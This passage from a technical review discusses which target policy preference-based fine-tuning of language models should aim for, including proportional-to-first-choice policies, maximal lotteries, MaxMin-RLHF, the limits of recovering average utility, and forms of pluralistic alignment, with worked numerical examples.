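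### Other endpoints

Once a developer has a target policy q, interpolation is easy. Minimising KL(q‖π) + λ KL(π_ref‖π) gives

π_λ = (q + λπ_ref) / (1 + λ),

which extends the weighted average from EXPO's compositional loss to any number of responses. Training needs only samples from q and from the reference. The hard part is finding q.

#### Policies proportional to first choices

One candidate for q is the set of first-choice shares. Sampling from these shares means picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship. A loss could target these shares directly if each rater chose a favourite from the whole set of responses. Kim and colleagues have only pairwise comparisons, so they approximate the shares. Everyone whose favourite is y prefers it to each alternative, so the first-choice share of y cannot exceed its lowest pairwise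 preference probability, u(y). Their policy gives each response y a probability proportional to u(y).

In the shared example, u is 2/3 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/7 for c. The policy is about (0.58, 0.29, 0.125), which is close to π*, and it guarantees every response at least seven eighths of its true first-choice share. No method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of that share for every population, where M is the number of responses. A loss would need an estimate of every pairwise probability, or a model that predicts them, and a second stage to fit the policy. Duplicates remain a problem, because splitting a into two wordings raises their combined probability from 58% to 68%.

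Kim and colleagues also show that no rule can both guarantee every group some share and always give the response that beats all others by majority. They therefore add a parameter that moves their policy from proportionality towards a single winner. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, moving towards a single winner raised the win rate against random choice from 60% to 78%, but the lowest ratio of a film's probability to its first-choice share fell from 0.49 to 0.

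The language-model results are weaker. On questions about favourite colours, a Qwen2.5-3B model fine-tuned at the most proportional setting had a lowest ratio of 0.09. This was better than DPO's 0.00, but at least one colour still got less than a tenth of its share. The model's win rate was 62%, against 86% for DPO.

#### Maximal lotteries and the worst-off group

The equilibrium of Nash learning is another possible endpoint. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects it to maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. A loss for this endpoint has to compare responses with the current policy's output, as online IPO does. The equilibrium can be far from proportional. In a construction by Kim and colleagues, ten responses could each be the favourite of about a tenth of people, with one group slightly larger than average and another slightly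 smaller. If people are indifferent among the nine responses that aren't their favourite, the equilibrium always gives the largest group's favourite, and about 90% of people never get their first choice.

MaxMin-RLHF instead maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off group. If 70% of people want y₁, 30% want y₂ and each group gains equally from its favourite, the best policy under this objective gives each response half the time, regardless of group size. The objective requires a separate reward for each group, which MaxMin-RLHF estimates by fitting a mixture of reward models.

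A developer might prefer to maximise people's average score, so that strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover that average from pooled comparisons, even with two raters, two responses and unlimited data. For example, a 60% preference for y₁ could come from two raters who each choose it 60% of the time, which gives it an average score lead of 0.4. It could also come from one rater who chooses it 99.99% of the time and another who chooses it 20% of the time, which gives it an average lead of 3.9. Reaching this endpoint would require data on which rater gave each label or on how strongly raters feel.

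#### Pluralistic alignment

Of the three aims in the work on pluralistic alignment that Kim and colleagues summarise, distributional pluralism is closest to the strong criterion. It matches a model's outputs to the distribution of views in a population, so the developer must choose which population to match. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labels pooled from an unrepresentative group of contractors do not represent society's preferences. Suppose 90% of one group and 30% of another prefer y₁. If the groups are equally large but the first supplies 80% of the raters, the measured preference for y₁ is 78%, while the population's is 60%. Reweighting the labels corrects this without changing the loss, but only if the developer knows each rater's group.

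Steerable pluralism adapts the model to a particular user or set of values. The policy takes the user's attributes as an extra input, and the loss compares the policy with the preferences of people who share those attributes. The more the people in each group agree, the less it matters whether the endpoint is π* or the mode.

Overton pluralism puts the range of reasonable views into one response. An answer could do this by telling the restaurant chain how its customers split, or by describing a common misconception and explaining why it is wrong. Even the mode policy could give such answers, so the loss would not have to change. But the training data would have to include them, and raters would have to prefer them to answers that simply took the raters' side.
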